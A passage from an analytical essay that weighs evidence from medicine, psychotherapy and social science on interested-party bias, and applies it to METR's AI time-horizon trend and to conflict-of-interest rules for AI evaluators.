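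Some of the gap may not be bias, because a company might pay mainly for trials of drugs it already expects to work, or test them against weak rivals. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, reduced this problem by pooling research that compared similar trials, 2,725 in all. Commercially funded trials exaggerated the benefit by 5% on average, with an interval from 15% too high to 6% too low. The exaggeration was 12% in research that looked at trials where the funder had probably influenced the work, but research that looked only at who had paid found none. The team had planned this comparison in advance but wanted others to confirm it because it didn't match earlier findings. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and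 colleagues, gives a preliminary figure of 10% from a larger project that includes some of the same people.

The economist Tamar Oostrom compared trials of exactly the same drugs. The drug company Wyeth, for example, paid for 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Even if funding made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

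The pattern is much clearer across many such pairs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that an antidepressant or antipsychotic looked 49% more effective in trials its manufacturer sponsored than in trials against the same rivals without that sponsorship. This figure is on a different scale from Nejstgaard and colleagues' percentages. Most of the effect came from companies not publishing disappointing trials. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors designed their trials differently, at least in features such as dose, length and the patients' age. The effect was smaller after 2005, when leading journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, though other things changed in those years too.

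Some researchers argue that readers should judge a study's methods directly, not mark it down just because a company paid for it. *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* (2024) discusses a survey of trials in three major journals. Industry-funded trials were more often blinded and posted their results on a public registry more often, but they also had smaller samples and more often used a placebo as the comparison. Judging the methods directly is good advice when they are visible, but readers can't do this for unpublished trials.

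### Who designed the test

METR invented the time horizon, so its closest counterparts are researchers who evaluate their own tests. Drug companies are a weaker comparison because they don't usually invent the scales doctors use to measure their drugs. In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) studied nine tools that psychiatrists and prison services use to judge whether someone will offend again. They collected 83 studies covering 30,165 people and checked whether each tool did better when one of its designers was an author of the study.

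They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio,

$$\frac{\text{odds that the tool flags a person who later offends}}{\text{odds that the tool flags a person who doesn't}}.$$

The tools scored 6.22 in their designers' studies (95% interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 in independent ones (2.45 to 3.88), where a useless tool would score 1. If a tool flagged half of the people who never offend, it would also flag 86% of those who do at the designers' score, and about 75% at the independent score.

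The evidence for this twofold gap is limited because only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers. The main analysis counted people at moderate or high risk as flagged. When Singh and colleagues counted only those at high risk, they found no clear effect. The gap was also not statistically significant when they treated a tool's translators as designers. After they adjusted for the offence, age and ethnicity of the people tested, the estimated effect was still large but less certain.

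A designer's better results could also be correct. Designers know their tool well, may train its users more carefully, and may test it on the kind of people they built it for. If so, the independent studies partly measure misuse of the tool. Singh and colleagues found no sign that training or agreement between raters explained the gap, but training was reported for only about a third of the samples. They also suspected that designers leave poor results unpublished. None of the 25 studies by designers or translators disclosed the connection, although 6 of the 16 journals asked authors to declare conflicts.

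Earlier reviews of this question had disagreed. In one, the tools' scores correlated with later offending at 0.37 in designers' studies and 0.28 in independent ones. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had co-written two of the tools, then reanalysed the evidence on those two and found roughly equal accuracy in both kinds of study. A master's thesis supervised by designers of other such tools also found no difference. Singh and colleagues criticised both for not running proper statistical tests. The two reviews that found little or no difference were thus written or supervised by tool designers, but three reviews are too few to prove anything.

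*Are there researcher allegiance effects in diagnostic validation studies of the PHQ-9?* (Manea, Boehnke and colleagues, 2017) compared studies of a questionnaire that doctors widely use to screen for depression. Seven studies had links to its developers or to Pfizer, which had funded its development, and 20 did not. The diagnostic odds ratio was 64.40 in the linked studies and 15.05 in the others. If the questionnaire wrongly flagged 10% of people without depression, it would catch 88% of people with depression at the first ratio and 63% at the second. With a simpler way of scoring the answers, the ratios were 49.31 and 24.96.

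Manea and colleagues declined to call this bias because the two groups of studies also differed in quality and in whom they tested. The team couldn't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the researchers' loyalties. Some independent researchers, for example, tested people with brain injuries or Parkinson's disease, in whom depression may be harder to recognise.

### Belief in a treatment

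Psychotherapists have argued for decades about researchers' allegiance, meaning a researcher's belief that one therapy is better than another. Therapists always know which treatment they are giving, so a trial can't be fully blind. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* lists several ways allegiance could affect a result, such as training some therapists poorly or leaving negative findings unpublished.

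Munder and colleagues tested this with 79 direct comparisons of therapies from 48 studies of depression and post-traumatic stress. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* describes their finding that the favoured therapy's advantage depended more on researchers' allegiance to it in studies with weaker methods. Munder and colleagues suggest that researchers take less care over the therapy they don't believe in. For example, its therapists may be less committed or deliver it less well.

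Critics reply that a researcher may favour a therapy because earlier trials showed that it works. That would explain a link between belief and results, but it doesn't readily explain why Munder and colleagues found a stronger link where the methods were weak. Their finding therefore points to some real bias, though poor studies could differ from good ones in other ways too.

Researchers' allegiance to a therapy can change how it ranks against others. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* cites research in which supportive therapy for depression worked as well as other treatments once the analysis allowed for allegiance. It also warns against seeing allegiance as a deliberate attempt to skew results, because people ordinarily believe in their own ideas. One remedy is a trial in which supporters of each therapy plan and supervise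 their own side.

### Seventy-one teams and one dataset

Researchers can rarely see how their beliefs affect their results, because different teams usually have different data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave many teams the same international surveys and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before the teams began, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

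Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the 1,253 estimates from 71 teams. Among the estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% from pro-immigration teams. The average estimates were close, at −0.019 and 0.014 respectively. But the gap widened to 0.085 once Borjas and Breznau allowed for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of the estimates to the 63rd.

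Five decisions accounted for 68% of the gap, including whether to count immigrants already living in a country or new arrivals, and which countries and years to use. No single decision mattered much, but certain combinations produced the most extreme results, and only teams on one side used them. Other participants, who rated the methods without seeing any results, scored both camps lower than the moderates.

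The original team had concluded from the same data that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. Breznau was an author of both papers. The first analysis compared teams that had made similar decisions, and Borjas and Breznau argue that this hid the effect of researchers' views, because those views influence the results through the decisions.

Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl then challenged the new result. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026), they report that the way Borjas and Breznau classified disciplines had effectively removed 80 estimates from four teams, all of which went against the claim. When Auspurg and Brüderl restored them, the effect was no longer significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* adds that none of the 81 other reasonable analyses they tried gave a significant effect,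 which appeared only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants.

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau replied that there was no coding error, and kept their conclusion. The statistician Andrew Gelman noticed that this reply put a star, which normally marks statistical significance, on results with a *p*-value below 0.20, though the usual cutoff is 0.05. In *The new rule in economics*, Gelman takes this as a sign of noisy data, but adds that a noisy estimate doesn't prove the effect is zero.

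The study had other weaknesses, including that only nine teams opposed immigration. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses, since the surveys covered six kinds of public support, from pensions to housing. It also isn't obvious which answer a supporter of immigration would want. A reader of the post about the reanalysis remarked that libertarians may favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for welfare.

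I would not rest much on the ideological effect, given how easily it disappears.

Even if the finding is taken at face value, the teams' views, disciplines, skills and size together explained only about 7% of the variation in their estimates. The wide spread of estimates among competent people is much better established. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* cites this experiment as evidence that results can differ widely even when researchers have good reason to be accurate.

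### How much carries over to AI trends

Research on bias is itself subject to publication bias, because a paper that finds bias is more interesting than one that finds none. The team behind the 4,936-trial database, which produced the preliminary 10% figure, expects less of this distortion than in earlier work. Its full results are not out yet, and the funding effects published so far are probably somewhat too large.

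The violence-risk studies are the closest parallel to METR. A tool's designer wants to show that the tool works, and the equivalent for METR is showing that the time horizon measures something real and that models follow a regular trend. The comparison therefore gives more reason to doubt that the trend is as smooth as reported than to doubt that it is as steep. The designers had more to gain financially than METR does, though, since they could sell manuals and training or work as expert witnesses.

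In psychotherapy research, the suspected bias comes from researchers neglecting the comparison treatment. METR's trend compares new models with old ones, so putting less effort into the old models would have a similar effect. METR's uneven tuning in 2025 made this possible, though nobody has shown that it steepened the trend. Munder and colleagues' finding also suggests looking hardest for bias where METR's methods are weakest, on the long tasks that few people have completed under timed conditions.

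Oostrom's main mechanism, in which companies leave whole trials unpublished, is harder to apply to METR, because readers would ask for a famous model's score if METR left it out. Cochrane's finding about conclusions fits METR better, since critics objected more to the launch publicity than to the technical paper.

In the immigration dispute, comparing teams that made similar decisions could hide an effect of ideology on those decisions. Similarly, outside reanalyses that keep METR's tasks can't rule out that METR's beliefs influenced its choice of tasks. Reanalyses that change one decision at a time might also miss a combination of decisions that affects the result.

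Nobody can know what a different organization in METR's place would have reported about AI progress since 2019, and few outsiders have timed people on new tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute came closest to an independent check. METR's results gave a doubling time about 11% shorter than the institute's own security tasks did, but the difference in subject could explain that gap as easily as bias could.

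On the other hand, people should find errors in an AI trend sooner. The violence studies followed people for an average of nearly four and a half years to see who offended. New AI models arrive every few months, and anyone can compare them with a published trend. METR's data are also mostly public, whereas Singh and colleagues had to write to other researchers for most of theirs. These advantages are smaller when METR changes its tasks while adding new models.

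The studies from other fields justify some suspicion of METR's work before anyone looks at it, but they don't show how much to adjust its trend, because an odds ratio doesn't convert into a doubling time. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader expects groups like METR to report doubling times that are 10% too short on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between groups. About one group in six would then report doubling times that are too long, so the average doesn't show that any particular group overstates the speed of progress.

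Now suppose an independent study repeats METR's measurement and finds no gap, with a standard error of *u* percentage points. If both uncertainties follow a normal distribution, the reader should expect a remaining bias of

$$10\% \times \frac{u^2}{10^2+u^2}.$$

The expected bias falls to 2% with a precise study (*u* = 5), but only to 8% with a rough one (*u* = 20).

An interested party can also report good results because the thing it measured is good. Results from the independent violence studies varied so much that, if they followed a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of them matched or beat the designers' average. A score that high is therefore not enough to conclude that a designer produced it.

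## Whether disclosure rules or separate institutions would help

Most fields ask researchers to declare their interests because readers can't tell from a result whether an interest produced it. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applied the same test to the whole network of evaluators. METR promises to reduce such conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

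The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI. The company that makes a system must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. Evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts, including shares in the company and staff who also work for it or its direct competitors. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to December 2025 and notes that Transluce founded and chairs the forum. METR reported that its own staff had contributed to the standard, so the evaluators helped write the conditions under which they count as independent.

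### What the rules leave out

Both sets of rules mainly cover an evaluator's ties to the company it is assessing. METR says its policy is meant to keep its "assessments of companies" accurate and impartial. But the time-horizon chart compares models from many companies, and the suspicion about it stems from METR's own mission and forecasts.

Cotra forecast that METR's time horizon would pass 100 hours in 2026, but could correctly report having no job at an AI company and no shares in one without revealing that forecast. AEF-1's general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts might cover it, but only if an evaluator considered a prediction a conflict. METR's test would work better, since an outsider might well want to know that someone who chose the tasks had publicly predicted the result.

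If an employee's forecast creates a conflict of interest, METR could keep that person out of the measurement work. It can't remove the conflicts created by its mission or its ownership of the metric this way, because everyone who works on the chart shares them.

Rules in other fields define conflicts more broadly. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, counts academic competition and intellectual beliefs as possible sources of conflict. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) defines a conflict as any financial or other personal consideration that could compromise a researcher's judgment in designing, conducting or reporting research. This definition would cover the choice of tasks for a metric, although the policy is about money, as its title indicates.

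Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued in *Why Having a (Non-Financial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016) that everyone has beliefs, so treating beliefs as conflicts of interest distracts from financial ties, which people can give up. This is a fair objection to asking METR's staff to declare that they worry about AI. It applies less to asking them to declare a dated, numerical forecast of the thing they measure, because few people have made such a forecast and anyone can check it.

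### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman's first post on evaluators' independence, people involved in the forum recommended AEF-1. Bak-Coleman replied on 3 December, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), that the 19-page document left out protections that are standard elsewhere. By comparison, the medical editors' policy is about a page long. About a third of AEF-1's 39 references are to its authors' own work, and Bak-Coleman found no sign that it drew on the large literature on conflicts of interest.

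The clearest gap in AEF-1's checklist is that it covers people who work for the company being evaluated during the evaluation, but not those who have just left it, recently consulted for it or have a job offer from it. The journal *PNAS* counts interests from the 48 months before a paper's submission, and the medical editors' disclosure form goes back 36 months. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that assessed OpenAI, among other companies. Bak-Coleman points out that the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists Hewitt as a contributor on GPT-4o's system card, its published account of the model's safety testing. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

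In METR's assessment of Anthropic, a team member who had discussed a job at the company still counted as a "No" on simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks voluntarily. The AEF-1 checklist did not require it to do so, which is a weakness in AEF-1.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly prevent a competitor from controlling an evaluator. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still owns the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1 but could continue the work. The American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A panelist with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

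The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is stricter than the parts of AEF-1 that Bak-Coleman criticises, though it came out in September, too early to be a reply to that criticism. Under its conditions, companies should not own or govern the evaluators inside them, or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should accept no payment or "other reward" that depends on what they find. The letter also calls for several evaluators at each company, free to explain where they disagree.

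### Future access

An evaluator may also want a company to invite it back. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who fears that he will miss out on a job offer and later assignments unless his report is glowing. The letter's ban on contingent rewards would do little to help, because a company can favor friendly evaluators without putting that preference in writing.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. It let companies withdraw quietly, challenged relatively few redactions and avoided conspicuous comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is usually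 good practice, but a group that checked unflattering claims more strictly than flattering ones would produce reports biased towards the companies.

Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. In October 2026 it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. This lets METR see much more but also gives it more to lose. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has there. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. An accountant would generally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

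Disclosing a hope for future access does little, because every evaluator that hopes to return could make the same disclosure. A longer contract would help more, because criticism would put fewer future assessments at risk. In the earlier example, an evaluator that criticized a company harshly lost one of ten future assessments on average. If the company had already guaranteed five of the ten, the evaluator would lose only half an assessment on average.

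### What disclosure does to advisers and readers

Even complete disclosure may not produce better information. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students guessed how much money was in jars of coins that they saw only briefly from a distance. Each received advice from another student, who had looked more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The experimenters told only some of the guessers that their adviser would earn more from a high guess.

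| Adviser's pay | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the guessers knew about their incentive. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers expected the guessers to discount their advice, and felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning. Advisers with a disclosed conflict gave estimates $7.68 higher than advisers paid for accuracy did, and the guessers took off only about half of that. As a result, the guesses were $3.93 higher than under honest advice when the conflict was disclosed, but only $2.60 higher when it was kept secret.

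The same researchers found similar effects in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), but later work identified conditions under which disclosure helps. Advisers in their first experiment couldn't avoid the conflict of interest. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers avoid it in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), and more did so when they would otherwise have to disclose it. Sah (2019) also found that disclosure could reduce bias where professional norms put the client first, by reminding advisers of those norms.

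METR's situation is closer to these later experiments. It can avoid some conflicts, as it does by declining money from AI companies, and it has a reputation to protect over many publications. Critics can also rerun much of its analysis, whereas an adviser in the coin experiment could exaggerate without anyone examining the advice. There is little reason to think that disclosure has made METR exaggerate.

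The evidence about readers is more discouraging. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), by Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues, reports a trial at a medical journal with about 1,500 submitted papers. Some reviewers saw the authors' conflicts of interest and others didn't, but both groups gave the papers an average of about 2.7 out of 5. The reviewers may have thought the conflicts were harmless, or they may not have known how much to mark a paper down. Readers of METR's chart would find it even harder to adjust, because METR's various interests favour different numbers, whereas the guessers knew that their advisers wanted a high one.

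### Taking forecasts away from interested parties

Governments also forecast numbers in which they have a stake, so they have tried a stronger remedy. A finance minister who forecasts fast growth can promise more spending without admitting a larger deficit. Jeffrey Frankel examined official forecasts from 33 countries in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011). On average, governments overestimated growth by 0.4 percentage points one year ahead and 1.8 points three years ahead, and their budget balances by 0.2% and 1.5% of GDP over the same periods. The optimism was greatest in booms and in countries subject to the European Union's budget rules.

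Frankel recommended Chile's system, under which the government aims for a budget balance that allows for the state of the economy and the price of copper, a major export. One panel of outside experts estimates the economy's trend growth and another estimates the long-run price of copper, so a minister can't declare a temporary boom permanent. Official forecasts in Frankel's data were generally too optimistic, but Chile's were not. However, the panels protect only the inputs they control. The finance ministry still forecasts government revenue, and in 2024 revenue fell well short of that forecast.

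In *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013), Frankel and Jesse Schreger found less bias in eurozone countries where an independent institution provided the forecasts. This comparison probably overstates the institutions' effect, because governments that were already more honest may have been more willing to create them.

In Britain, the Office for National Statistics measures the economy, the Treasury sets the budget, and since 2010 a separate body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), has made the official forecasts. The OBR also publishes regular reviews of its own errors. Before 2010 the chancellor was responsible for the Treasury's forecasts, which repeatedly underestimated borrowing. The two institutions' accuracy is hard to compare because the Treasury had to forecast through a financial crisis and the OBR through a pandemic.

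Independence removed a motive for bias, since the OBR had no budget to protect, but its productivity forecasts were still too high for years. It kept expecting growth in output per hour to return towards its pace before 2008, and growth kept falling short. In November 2017 it cut its forecast of trend growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year, and in November 2025 it cut the forecast again. Its forecasters relied too much on the past, as people with no stake in a result often do.

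### How this would apply to METR

Moving only the forecasts to a separate institution would achieve less for METR than for the governments Frankel studied, because those governments controlled spending, while METR controls the metric it forecasts. Suppose that AI's true time horizon doubles every nine months but METR's tasks make it appear to double every seven. An outside forecaster who extends METR's trend will predict a doubling time of seven months, and METR's later measurements will appear to confirm it. Separation would stop METR from steering its measurements toward its own forecast, but the bias in the tasks would remain. The AI Futures Project already forecasts without controlling METR's measurements, and its *AI 2027* scenario still predicted progress that was too fast.

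An independent group could measure progress again using tasks it chose itself, and governments have started to build some capacity for this. The American standards agency NIST has launched a programme to evaluate AI models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has written its own security tasks and timed experts on them. But public bodies have to keep some things secret too. AISI summarises a paper in which its Canadian counterpart argued for maximum transparency about evaluations, except for dangerous information and material that could contaminate future tests.

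Governments also have interests. A government that wants to regulate AI might prefer alarming figures, and one that wants to attract AI companies might prefer reassuring ones. But a government agency that measured AI progress would be unlikely to share all of METR's interests, so agreement between the two would be stronger evidence that their measurements were right than agreement between METR and a group with the same donors.

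Other proposals would change who pays evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, and criticizes the current practice of companies running their own safety tests or choosing who does. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* would have the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with money raised through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Either plan could make an evaluator less dependent on one company, but would change little about the time-horizon chart, which METR already produces without the companies' money.

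### Why the same people do both

Forecasters know which measurements would be useful. The AI Futures Project gave less weight to time horizons partly because nobody knew how long a horizon an automated coder would need. A statistical office with no interest in that question might spend years improving its measurements of one-hour tasks, whereas METR had a reason to build longer tasks before the old ones became too easy for models.

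People who measure AI progress also know how forecasters can go wrong. Thomas Kwa of METR had worked with the underlying data and so could warn that the AI Futures Project's dates depended heavily on one poorly supported setting. A rule against forecasting by these groups might discourage such warnings, and it wouldn't stop readers from extending a straight line themselves, as Sequoia Capital did.

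Separation can also leave forecasters with poor data that they can't fix. In October 2023 the Office for National Statistics suspended its main employment estimates because too few people were answering its survey. The Office for Budget Responsibility then had to forecast the British job market without reliable data on it.

Skilled people and money are also scarce. METR lists about 25 technical staff, and any new institution would try to hire many of the same people. Governments can support separate bodies for statistics and forecasts because they need both every year. Nobody has committed to supporting AI measurement in a comparable way, and two underfunded groups could easily produce worse numbers than one.

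METR could separate measurement from forecasting internally with little disruption. Staff who have published forecasts of the time horizon could still suggest what to measure, but stay out of decisions about which tasks to add and when a measurement is reliable enough to publish. This would deal with the most specific conflict, in which someone helps produce the number used to judge their own forecast, though they would still share a mission with their colleagues.

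### Cheaper ways to find a bias

Outside replication is probably the best use of limited money. In the earlier example of a suspected 10% bias, one precise independent study that found no gap reduced the expected bias to 2%. A disclosure statement would leave it at 10%, because it gives readers a reason for suspicion but no new measurement. The study of new tasks described earlier would cost roughly $370,000, not counting failed attempts. A donor who doesn't fund METR could pay for it, and should promise in advance to publish the result, whatever it is.

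Critics could take part in such a study. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for a joint project on a related dispute. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that neither side moved much on the chance of catastrophe, but the participants did find questions whose answers would bring them somewhat closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The two sides may therefore be able to agree on a test even if they expect different results. They would also need to trust whoever ran it, which is a reason to have both sides design the tasks.

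If METR committed to an analysis plan before running the models, it would also have less room to choose methods that favor a convenient result, though it would need a new plan whenever it changed its tasks.

METR could also give its alternative trends the same prominence as its headline trend. In March 2025, when the leading model had a horizon of about an hour, its paper supported several doubling times. If the horizon doubled every 207 days, AI would reach month-long tasks around May 2029. At 172 days, the figure for models since 2023, it would reach them around September 2028, and at the four-month pace METR suspected for 2024, around September 2027. A chart with all three lines would have shown readers that the choice of which years to fit alone moved the date by more than a year and a half. It would also have included the line that best matched the 27-hour horizon METR reported in November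 2026.

Some readers would pick the trend line they liked, and journalists would often pick the steepest. METR would still decide which lines to draw, all based on its own tasks. But a critic who preferred another line could point to it on the same chart, and METR would no longer have to choose one doubling time for everyone.
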